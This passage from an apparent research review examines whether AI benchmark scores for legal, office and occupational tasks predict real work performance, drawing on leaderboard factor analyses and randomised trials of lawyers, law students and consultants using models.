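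OpenAI's scores have fallen instead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1, below the 49.0 of GPT-5, which is more than a year older. Muse Spark 1.3 leads PRBench but had the most hallucinations of the top fifteen models in the Artificial Analysis test, while GPT-6.2 Astra had very few. PRBench's scoring rule might favour models that cover many points, since a false statement loses points only if the rubric's writer foresaw it. Two models are too few to establish this, but a law firm should know that these rankings can be nearly opposite.

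### Legal products compared with lawyers

Unlike LAB and PRBench, two studies from 2025 included human baselines. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (February 2025) compares four commercial products with lawyers on seven tasks. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. An outside provider recruited lawyers of average skill. They received the work as if it came from an ordinary client, without knowing it was a test, and had two weeks to finish it. An automatic grader calculated the share of required points that each answer included.

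| Task | Lawyers | Best product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1 | 94.8 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 |
| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | 77.8 |
| Extracting information | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a chronology | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Marking up contracts | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Researching company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 |

The products did best where the answer was in a document somebody had already selected. Lawyers were ahead on contract mark-up and on multi-step research in EDGAR, the American database of company filings. The products' lead on extraction is within the margin of error, which is about three points on each score.

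Partial credit helped the products here. One question asked for every passage about disclaimers of warranties, and the correct answer had three clauses. Every product found at least one but none found all three, so all of them would have scored zero under LAB's rule.

Law firms contributed 200 questions about American law to the second study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025). Three legal research products and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025, as did lawyers who could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The four products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

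ChatGPT and the specialised products were equally accurate (80%), but the specialised products scored six points higher on sources. All the participants except ChatGPT did worse on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction.

The size of the products' lead is uncertain. Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by 31 points on average, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the rest. These figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the total scores differ by only 5 to 9 points. The margins must have been calculated on some other basis, so the totals are safer to rely on. The lawyers tended to write short, direct answers, which a client might prefer but which Vals AI thinks lost them points for completeness.

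Both studies let vendors withdraw before publication, which is a more serious problem for a buyer. LexisNexis withdrew from the first, and Harvey dropped out of the company filings task. The second includes none of the market leaders, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor had taken part and then kept its results private. A vendor is more likely to withdraw after a poor result, so the published scores probably overstate how well legal products perform as a group. Both studies also predate the current models, which would probably do better.

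### Invented and misused citations

Lawyers have particular reason to worry about hallucinated citations, which have appeared in many court filings. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of legal research tools for this problem. The Stanford team first released its results in 2024. These tools search a legal database and write an answer from what they find, and some vendors had advertised them as free of hallucinations. The team counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if it declined to help or gave no support.

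LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated more often than either tool, on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on a site about law and technology.

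These numbers no longer describe the products on sale. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study very nice but outdated, and criticises people who still cite it against vendors. The Stanford team's definition of hallucination remains more useful than its rates. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest failure. A real case may come from the wrong jurisdiction or have been overruled, and a test that only checks whether the case exists would miss both problems.

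Firms could also use a model to check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested whether five models could find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that were correct, was only 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its alarms were correct. A lawyer relying on GPT-5 would have spent most of the checking time on citations that were fine and still missed about one error in six. All five models struggled with the subtler errors. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms, and a firm can test this cheaply by planting errors in its own old briefs.

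## Correlations between benchmark scores across many models

PRBench and the Artificial Analysis test ranked some of the same legal models in nearly opposite orders, but two rankings of a few models can disagree by chance. Leaderboards that publish many models' scores on a dozen or more benchmarks provide more data. Researchers can use them to calculate whether models that do well on exam-style questions also do well on work tasks, whether work-task benchmarks measure anything that other benchmarks miss, and how accurately a model's scores on a few benchmarks predict its scores on the rest.

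Model age can inflate all of these correlations. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will tend to agree if the leaderboard covers a few years of models. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability across a whole school, because older pupils have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but it hardly does so within one class. An insurer choosing among this autumn's models is comparing models of about the same age, so a correlation calculated across several years may be little help.

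### One factor behind twelve benchmarks

Zhu (2026, *One Capability or Many?*) analysed a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Each entry is a configuration, meaning a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. Zhu kept the 421 configurations with scores on at least eight of the twelve benchmarks, and based the main results on the 96 with scores on all twelve.

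Zhu classes four of the twelve as economic benchmarks: GDPval, Terminal-Bench (a set of command-line computer tasks) and two customer service tests in which an agent must follow a company's policies while dealing with a simulated customer. The other eight include graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and tests of scientific coding and instruction following. None is a licensing exam, so the results are better evidence about academic tests in general than about the bar exam or the CFA.

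Zhu's main tool was factor analysis, which psychologists developed for school and intelligence tests. People who do well on one such test tend to do well on the others, and factor analysis uses those correlations to estimate a few underlying quantities, or factors, that would produce them. With a single factor, it treats each test score as the factor multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a remainder specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would correlate at 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, and the sum of the squares over all the tests shows how much the factor explains.

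Zhu extracted three factors, with sums of squares of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The first factor therefore accounts for 7.79 / 10.45, or 74.5%, of the common variance, which is the variation the benchmarks share. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

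*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns at Oxford, had found much the same on an older leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance the scores shared, and it correlated with model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted in training). After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between scores fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

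### How much of the factor is a matter of dates

Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the first factor (an R² of 0.505, where 1 would be perfect prediction). Release date and the available data on model size together explained 46% of the variation in scores on the economic benchmarks, without any information about what the models could do.

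Zhu then subtracted from each score the part that release date predicted and ran the factor analysis again on the remainder. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This 14.9-point drop was just under the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect, but the near miss means little because the margin of error runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop, and Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's thesis. With one row per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24 points.

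Adjusting for release date also removes some real differences in ability, because models released later are better. A dominant factor remains after the adjustment, so models released at the same time still differ in general ability, though by less than the raw correlations suggest.

### Do work-task benchmarks measure something of their own?

If work-task benchmarks measured a separate ability, they would form a factor of their own. Zhu tested this by comparing the scores with random data of the same size. After standardization, the twelve benchmarks have a total variance of 12. The strongest factor accounts for 9.53 of it, while random data would rarely produce one above 1.79. The second strongest accounts for 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random data can reach. Only the first factor passes, with or without the adjustment for dates, so by this test the economic benchmarks measure the same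 thing as the rest.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the four economic benchmarks grouped together after the adjustment. But a knowledge quiz that deducts points for wrong answers joined the same group, so the group does not simply reflect paid work. The quiz had a loading of 0.69, higher than either customer service test (0.54 and 0.50).

Zhu's second test left out one economic benchmark and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. Zhu estimated the factors and the prediction formula on four fifths of the models and checked them on the remaining fifth, rotating until every model had been checked. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, and three factors explained 81%. The gain is small, but its margin of error excludes zero.

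The structural and predictive tests give different results because they set different thresholds. To count in the structural test, a second factor would have to account for about 13% of the variation, since chance patterns among 96 rows can be that strong. In the predictive test, an improvement in prediction only has to exceed its sampling error. The benchmarks can therefore contain a little information beyond the general factor, but not enough to count as a second factor.

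Using three factors instead of the simple average improves predictions too little to matter much to a buyer. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations with the simple average and 0.43 with three factors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, a model predicted to be 0.3 standard deviations ahead of another really is ahead about 67% of the time with the simple average and 69% with three factors.

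The gain also depends on the kind of prediction formula. The figures above come from ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the factors and keeps the weights small. Zhu also tried two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cutoffs and predict the average score of each group. With these, three factors did worse than the simple average on all four economic benchmarks, and one method's squared error nearly doubled. This is probably because the sample is small. A weighted sum of three factors requires estimating only four numbers, but a tree that splits fewer than 80 models on three factors soon has only a few models in each group. The tree methods were also less accurate than ridge regression with the simple average alone, so their results show that the gain is fragile but are only weak evidence that the three factors add no information.

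Oddly, the first factor in Zhu's analysis explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores on its own, although it accounts for three quarters of the common variance. Zhu notes that these data only weakly determine the first factor's direction, which may be why. The simple average is the more reliable summary of general ability here.

Even the 77% overstates how well academic tests predict work. Zhu's predictors for each economic benchmark included the other three, and the leaderboard counts Terminal-Bench as an economic benchmark while listing a harder version of it among the rest. Zhu did not run the stricter test of leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once. The errors for individual models can also be large. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest of the bar exam scores from 2026 and the highest knowledge score in the actuarial study, but it was among the models that did worst on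 GDPval relative to their predicted scores.

### Predicting a whole scorecard from a few tests

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) uses the same overlap to try to save money on testing. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though fewer than a quarter of the possible scores exist. Two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks that models share. They could also predict a model's scores on other benchmarks from its scores on five, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, with a median error of 3.93 points.

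A median error of about four points is small enough to place a model roughly but too large to separate close competitors. Half of the predictions are off by more than that, and the three leading bar exam scores from 2026 span only 2.3 points. The predicted scores put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, but that figure allows a five-point margin for models whose true scores are close. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn that a benchmark can still be useful when its scores are predictable, because running it shows where a model fails.

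Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, recorded the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They then chose questions for each new model one at a time, based on its answers so far. After 16 questions, they could predict the model's average score on 112 tasks it had not attempted, with an average error under 7 points. After 128 questions, the error was still between 5 and 6 points. Because the error fell so little, most of what remains probably comes from features specific to each task, which more questions about other tasks cannot reveal. The main analysis left out reasoning models, and the tasks were things like multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code rather than professional documents.

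If benchmarks overlap this much, their labels may not mean much. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what they are supposed to measure, such as knowledge or reasoning. If the labels were accurate, two reasoning benchmarks would rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would, but often they did not. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same label. One widely reported test of social bias agreed more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias tests.

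That finding is directly relevant to the gap between exams and work. If an exam and a set of memos rank models differently, they may require different abilities, or they may differ only in answer format and scoring. Desai and colleagues excluded tasks that take more than one exchange or need a human grader, so their study cannot show how agents with tools would fit the pattern.

### Office tasks and occupations

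Samsung's *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison closer to work. It contains 1,329 requests in 12 languages of the kind people send to an office assistant, such as translating a document or analysing data. Each request has a checklist that includes expectations the request doesn't state, and a response passes only if it meets every item. OpenAI's o3 model graded the responses.

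Across 31 models, MMLU-Pro scores explained 83% of the variation in pass rates on the office tasks (a correlation of 0.91), and scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, explained 73% (0.85). These correlations are high enough that an employer could safely use either test to tell strong models from weak ones. Some models still ranked much higher or lower on the office tasks than on the tests. Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked 13th on MMLU-Pro and 8th on GPQA Diamond but 24th on the office tasks, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 16th and 19th on the two tests but 9th on the office tasks.

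Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, tested whether a benchmark built for an occupation predicts better than a general one. They used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks, to generate 50 requests per occupation for 43 of the 44 occupations in GDPval. One model played a worker describing a request that had saved time, and a stronger model checked that the request was realistic and could be answered. Ten models then responded to the requests, and a language model judged each response against one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

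Within each occupation, the team compared the resulting ranking of the ten models with their ranking on GDPval. The rank correlation averaged 0.67. In most comparisons with generic benchmarks, the occupational tests predicted the GDPval ranking at least as well, and seven of the nine comparisons were statistically significant. That is a respectable result for requests that cost less than $1,000 to generate. Wan and colleagues roughly estimate that GDPval's tasks cost more than $500,000. A firm could afford to build such a test for a job that GDPval does not cover.

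With only ten models, a measured rank correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.92. Averaging over 43 occupations does not remove this uncertainty, because the same ten models appear in each. The models were also a mixed group of older and cheaper ones, from Llama 3.3 to o3, which makes them easier to rank than today's leading models.

For some work activities, the study used both invented requests and real ones from public chat records. Model rankings from the two versions of the same activity had an average correlation of 0.67, while rankings from invented requests for two different sets of activities had a correlation of 0.86. Tests made the same way for different work agreed more closely than tests made differently for the same work, much as Desai and colleagues found for ordinary benchmarks. A buyer should therefore care at least as much about how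 a test was made as about the occupation in its title.

The gaps between models also varied by activity, and were widest for requests that involve teaching or advising and among the narrowest for three record-keeping activities. If the same holds for current models, an insurer should choose a model carefully for customer advice and could choose by price for filing.

### Time that models could save

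Wan and colleagues also estimated how much time models could save workers, which model rankings don't measure. They had a language model play a worker in each occupation, break a task into steps, and estimate how long each step took. After seeing an example of a chatbot's output, the model judged how much the chatbot would shorten each step. By this method, workers in 46.6% of American occupations could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of their tasks. An older method, which rates tasks against a fixed list of abilities that models are assumed to have, gives 68.7%.

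They then compared the estimates with Anthropic's published records of how people use Claude. Of the 7,159 tasks on which a model could save at least a quarter of the time, 79.4% had little or no recorded use. One of these is calculating an online merchant's revenue and expenses, where a model could write spreadsheet formulas and help reconcile bank statements with payment records. The most common obstacle to larger savings was physical work, followed by the need for live interaction or constant monitoring, and then by privacy rules and companies' own software. The last two are familiar obstacles in claims handling.

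The estimate of unused savings is plausible, but it probably overstates the gap. A task counted as used only if it made up at least 0.0025% of work-related conversations on Claude.ai. If conversations were spread evenly over O*NET's 18,796 tasks, each task would get about 0.005%. Traffic is concentrated in far fewer tasks, so many must fall below the threshold. People may also be doing these tasks with other products. Most importantly, the predicted savings are based on a model's estimates of how helpful a model would be in an imagined job, not on timing workers, so low use could also mean that some of the savings do not exist.

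### An outcome outside any benchmark

Every correlation so far links one test to another. To learn whether a test predicts something that matters in business, researchers need an outcome that benchmark designers don't control. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) uses the amount of money raised by projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps to fund new products. The researchers chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the models' training ended. They prepared an anonymous summary of about 500 words for each project. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, 870 comparisons in all, and predicted which would raise more. The researchers deposited the forecasts in a public archive before the results were known.

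The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a ranking that correlated 0.74 with the money raised. Three investors with business school training scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the pooled judgement of 346 managers scored 0.19. The task resembles an investment firm's first screening of proposals, except that everybody worked from the same short summary.

Csaszar and colleagues then compared the benchmark scores of 19 models with their forecasting accuracy. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam explained 32% of the variation in accuracy, while a programming test explained 9% and MMLU-Pro explained 4%. These correspond to correlations of about 0.57, 0.30 and 0.20.

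The team calls this part of its work exploratory, and it covers only 19 models. However, the link with Humanity's Last Exam is stronger than the correlation of 0.57 suggests, because the outcome is noisy. When the team repeated the tournament with 26 other projects, the two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.54. By the rule applied earlier to trading returns, no test could be expected to correlate with such an outcome at more than about 0.73, the square root of 0.54.

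Csaszar and colleagues conclude that forecasting rewards the ability to combine ideas across fields rather than recall of facts. Saturation is another possible explanation, since strong models already scored close to 90% on MMLU-Pro, while Humanity's Last Exam was still hard enough to separate them. Both are exam-style tests with known answers, so this evidence suggests that exam scores can correlate with real results if the exam is hard enough for the models tested.

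Other benchmarks would have been misleading predictors of the tournament's results. Claude models ranked near the bottom, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.1, was the best model on GDPval when OpenAI published that test in 2025. At least in those models, doing an accountant's or a lawyer's task well is evidently a different skill from guessing what the public will pay for.

Which ranking looks better also depends on the outcome chosen. The managers' pooled ranking had a correlation of 0.19, but its top five projects raised 85% as much as the actual top five. The best investor's ranking had a correlation of 0.45, while its top five raised 50% as much. A rank correlation gives as much weight to misordering two poor projects as to missing the best one. Investors get most of their returns from a few successes, so they would prefer the managers' list.

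Trading returns are an even noisier outcome, so benchmarks can hardly predict them. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Yu and colleagues found that models that did well in one market did not necessarily do well in another.

### How often benchmark builders check

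Few benchmarks come with evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences, mostly in recent years up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting those whose researchers merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

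Other omissions matter more to an employer. Only 31.2% of the articles compared the results with a more realistic setting, and only 32.4% with a human baseline. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the articles used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models. Human exams and similar existing material supplied questions for 38.2% of the benchmarks. The reviewed articles run only to 2024, before GDPval, Harvey's legal benchmark and most other work-task benchmarks. These newer benchmarks are more realistic, though several still lack a human baseline.

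Fixing a benchmark's faulty questions does not necessarily make it a better predictor. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on four well-known tests of common sense, on improved versions that dropped or rephrased faulty questions, and on eight other tasks that require common sense, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. None of the improved versions predicted performance on the other tasks consistently better than the original. One rephrased test was a much worse predictor, and its correlation with the false-belief task fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

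### Choosing between contemporaries

Gevers and Daelemans also measured how much a buyer would lose by choosing a model on its common-sense scores. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a common-sense test and one of the other tasks. Random ordering of 23 models would give an average difference of about 7.7 places, so the common-sense tests predicted rank only slightly better than chance. The three best models on one list were rarely the three best on the other. After the researchers controlled for each model's size, family and scores on unrelated tests, no correlation remained statistically significant. With 23 models, this check could miss a real link, and some of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions. The models were also small or old by current standards.

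In Zhu's results, the simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in economic scores, a correlation of about 0.88. The range restriction formula from the hiring studies gives a rough estimate of how much lower the correlation would be on a shortlist of similar leading models. It assumes that prediction errors are as large on the shortlist as among all 96 configurations.

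| Spread of general ability on the shortlist, compared with all 96 configurations | Expected correlation with economic scores |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.88 |
| Half as wide | 0.68 |
| Three tenths as wide | 0.48 |
| One tenth as wide | 0.18 |

The actuarial results show this pattern. Knowledge scores predicted the order of all nine models well, but predicted the order of the best five much less well. The pattern also supports Zhu's advice to compare models from the same release period, because a ranking of models released months apart is largely a ranking by date. Within one release period, a buyer can probably use general scores to narrow the field to a few candidates, but will need a test on the firm's own work to choose among them.

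Zhu's correlations also cannot show whether any model is good enough to use, because standardizing every benchmark removes the level of the scores and keeps only the differences between models.

OpenAI's o1 answered 89% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly and passed 67% of Samsung's office tasks. An employer who knew its MMLU-Pro score and the correlation of 0.91 could have guessed that o1 would rank near the top on the office tasks, but not that it would fail a third of them.

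## Experiments with people who use the models

Almost every score so far comes from a model or a person working alone. Most professionals who use a model ask it something, read the answer and decide what to keep, so how much they gain depends on them as well as on the model.

Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time. If its users keep 95% of its correct answers and fix half of its wrong ones, their final answers are right 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 90.5% of the time. If they keep only 80% of the correct answers and fix 30% of the wrong ones, the result is 75%. Someone who gets 85% right alone would therefore do better with the model in the first case and worse in the second. An exam or a work-task benchmark can estimate the model's 90% accuracy, but not how often users keep its correct answers or fix its wrong ones.

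A randomised trial measures the combined result of person and model. Researchers randomly choose who gets the model, then compare the two groups' work. The difference is called the uplift. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference can be attributed to the model. If a firm instead compared employees who use a model with those who don't, it would partly be comparing keen employees with reluctant ones.

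### Law students with GPT-4

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) described the first such trial of legal analysis in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They ran it in the summer of 2023, a few months after GPT-4 was reported to have passed the bar exam. The 59 participants, all students or recent graduates of the University of Minnesota Law School, first watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4 for legal work.

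Each participant then did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, two with GPT-4 and two without. They drafted a complaint for a federal court, a two-page contract between a homeowner and a painter, a handbook section on employees' right to take breaks to pump breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergy warning. The researchers graded the work without knowing which pieces had been written with GPT-4.

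| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Grade without (out of 4.0) | Grade with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | 3.14 | 3.31 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Handbook section | 37 | 29 | 21% | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | 2.92 | 2.85 |

All four time savings were statistically significant. The average times for the four tasks add up to 8.5 hours without GPT-4 and 6.9 hours with it, a 19% reduction. Quality improved significantly only on the contract, by about two thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. GPT-4 had done well on the bar exam, which rewards good answers, but it mostly helped these students work faster.

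GPT-4 helped least with the memo, which required reading four court cases. Of the tasks, the memo is most like the bar exam's performance test, which is part of the written half of the exam, where GPT-4 had ranked much lower than on multiple choice. The results for the separate parts of the exam would therefore have given an employer a better forecast than the overall pass. The students also had to paste cases into GPT-4 two or three pages at a time, which current models don't require.

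The differences in gain between the tasks are less certain than the average gain. One group of students used GPT-4 on the complaint and the contract, and the other used it on the handbook and the memo. If the first group were better at drafting by a tenth of a grade point, the apparent gain would be higher on its two tasks and lower on the other two, by enough to explain the whole gap between the pairs. The groups' first-semester grades were nearly identical, but such grades only roughly predict drafting skill. A difference in skill would not change the average gain over all four tasks, 0.10 grade points, because the two errors would cancel.

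### Newer models and legal databases

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and Vincent AI, a research tool that draws on a legal database. Law students from Minnesota and Michigan completed six assignments with o1-preview, with Vincent or without AI. The working paper of March 2025 had 127 students. In *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version.

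In the published version, both Vincent and o1-preview significantly improved the quality of the work. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. The working paper had reported productivity gains of 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reported the working paper's finding that work done with o1-preview scored 10% to 28% higher on four assignments, and work done with Vincent 8% to 15% higher. The gains were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool improved work on the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement, and the evidence on accuracy was mixed.

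In the working paper, o1-preview cut time by at most 28% and raised quality by at most 28%. Even if both had happened on the same assignment, quality per hour would have risen by 78% (1.28 / 0.72), well short of the 140% productivity gain the paper reports. The researchers may have averaged each student's own ratio of quality to time, and a few very fast students can push up that average. The separate figures for time and quality are a safer basis for a law firm's staffing plans.

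The counts of hallucinations come from the working paper too. vLex, which then owned Vincent, quotes them in its release *Ready for Primetime* (2025) as 3 in the work done with Vincent, 4 in the work done without AI and 11 in the work done with o1-preview. Work done with Vincent therefore had only one fewer hallucination than work done without AI. The gap between 11 and 4 is more suggestive, but if o1-preview added no risk, a gap at least that wide in either direction would still arise by chance about one time in eight. The published abstract reports only that Vincent did not introduce more hallucinations.

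GPT-4 had barely improved students' work, while these tools clearly improved it. The most obvious explanation is that o1-preview is a stronger model, in which case general benchmark scores would have correctly predicted the improvement. However, the assignments and the training had also changed, and two trials cannot show how much each change contributed.

The type of assistance also matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints with machine assistance. Automatic highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% without reducing quality, while automatic summaries neither saved time nor improved quality.

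### Taking the model away

A firm that trains junior lawyers also has to ask whether they still learn the law if a model reads it for them. Four Minnesota law professors, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, tested this on about 100 second- and third-year students and published the results in April 2026. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft, describes the four stages:

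1. In 75 minutes, students read five legal sources on an unfamiliar subject and wrote a memo setting out the rule. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. In ten minutes, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions without the sources or AI.
3. In an hour, everyone applied the rule to a client's problem, without AI but with their first memo to hand.
4. In 20 minutes, everyone revised that second memo with Gemini.

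Students who had Gemini at the first stage wrote memos that were 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The professors had predicted that these students would then do worse without it, but the students did better. Schwarcz explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that this advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo, and concluded that Gemini had helped the students understand the rules.

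A simpler possible explanation is that students could consult their first memos at the third stage, and those who had used Gemini had much better ones. Better notes would help even a student who had understood no more than the others, and this advantage would also disappear after the adjustment. The multiple-choice stage is a cleaner test of understanding because students could not use their notes. Its results showed no sign that using Gemini had harmed comprehension, which is reassuring but weaker than evidence of an improvement.

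At the last stage, when everyone used Gemini, students with weak memos improved them, while students with strong memos often made theirs slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students under time pressure accepted edits that blurred their meaning. Some of this pattern would appear even without Gemini, because an unusually high score is partly due to luck with the grader, and the memo's next version will tend to score lower. There was no comparison group to show how much of the decline Gemini caused.

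### Checking court files against a list

When somebody sued for a debt does not respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling for the other side without a trial. The Los Angeles Superior Court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted the request. Of these cases, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

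The team built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the supporting passages in the file. They recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training with a court attorney's materials, and assigned them at random to review 12 cases each with or without the assistant. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students had up to ten minutes per case.

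| Requirement | Students alone (% correct) | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78 | 87 | 88 | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 | 31% |
| Who has owned the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 | 18% |
| Evidence that the defendant agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 | 7% |
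| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 | 24% |

Averaged over the seven rows, students alone were right 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93% and students with the assistant 94%. Testing the assistant alone would have predicted the gain from using it better in this trial than in any other trial here. The larger the assistant's lead over unaided students on a requirement, the more its help tended to raise accuracy. The main exception is the last row.

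But the help may have mattered most in the last row, which covers the 18 reviews where the request exceeded what the complaint had asked for. Unaided students caught 11 of these and assisted students caught 17. Assisted students also rejected slightly more correct requests, so overall accuracy rose by only one point. A court that cares more about overcharged defendants than about extra paperwork would value catching more excessive requests far more than that one-point gain.

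The researchers linked every recommendation to its source because earlier studies had found that people follow a model's wrong advice more readily when it comes with a free-form explanation. The design seems to have worked, since students caught most of the wrong recommendations, though they still accepted some that they would probably have avoided alone. Students saved the most time on requirements that involve searching many pages for one fact, where checking an answer takes much less time than finding it.

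This trial is probably more informative for insurers than the drafting studies, because a claims handler also checks a long file against a fixed set of rules. But the time savings may not carry over. The students' time per case fell 26%, from nearly six minutes to a little over four, and the court's attorneys already spend a little over four minutes.

### When the model is wrong

Finance, accounting and insurance have far fewer such trials than law. Mercor had planned one with accountants, until a model working alone scored 100% on the tasks Mercor had chosen. The closest large trial is from management consulting. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some with GPT-4 and some without. The experiment took place in 2023, but a journal published it only in March 2026.

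One set of 18 tasks, which the researchers expected GPT-4 to be good at, involved developing a new product and planning its launch. According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher.

The researchers designed the other assignment, a business case, so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with what people had said in interviews. Without GPT-4, 84.5% reached the correct answer. Two other groups had GPT-4, and one of them also received a short course on writing instructions for it. In these two groups, 60.0% and 70.6% reached the correct answer.

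If GPT-4 gave a wrong answer every time, the repair rate from the formula above would be about 65%, the average of the two groups. The consultants could have reached the right answer 84.5% of the time by ignoring GPT-4, so they were worse at correcting a plausible wrong answer than at working out the right one from scratch.

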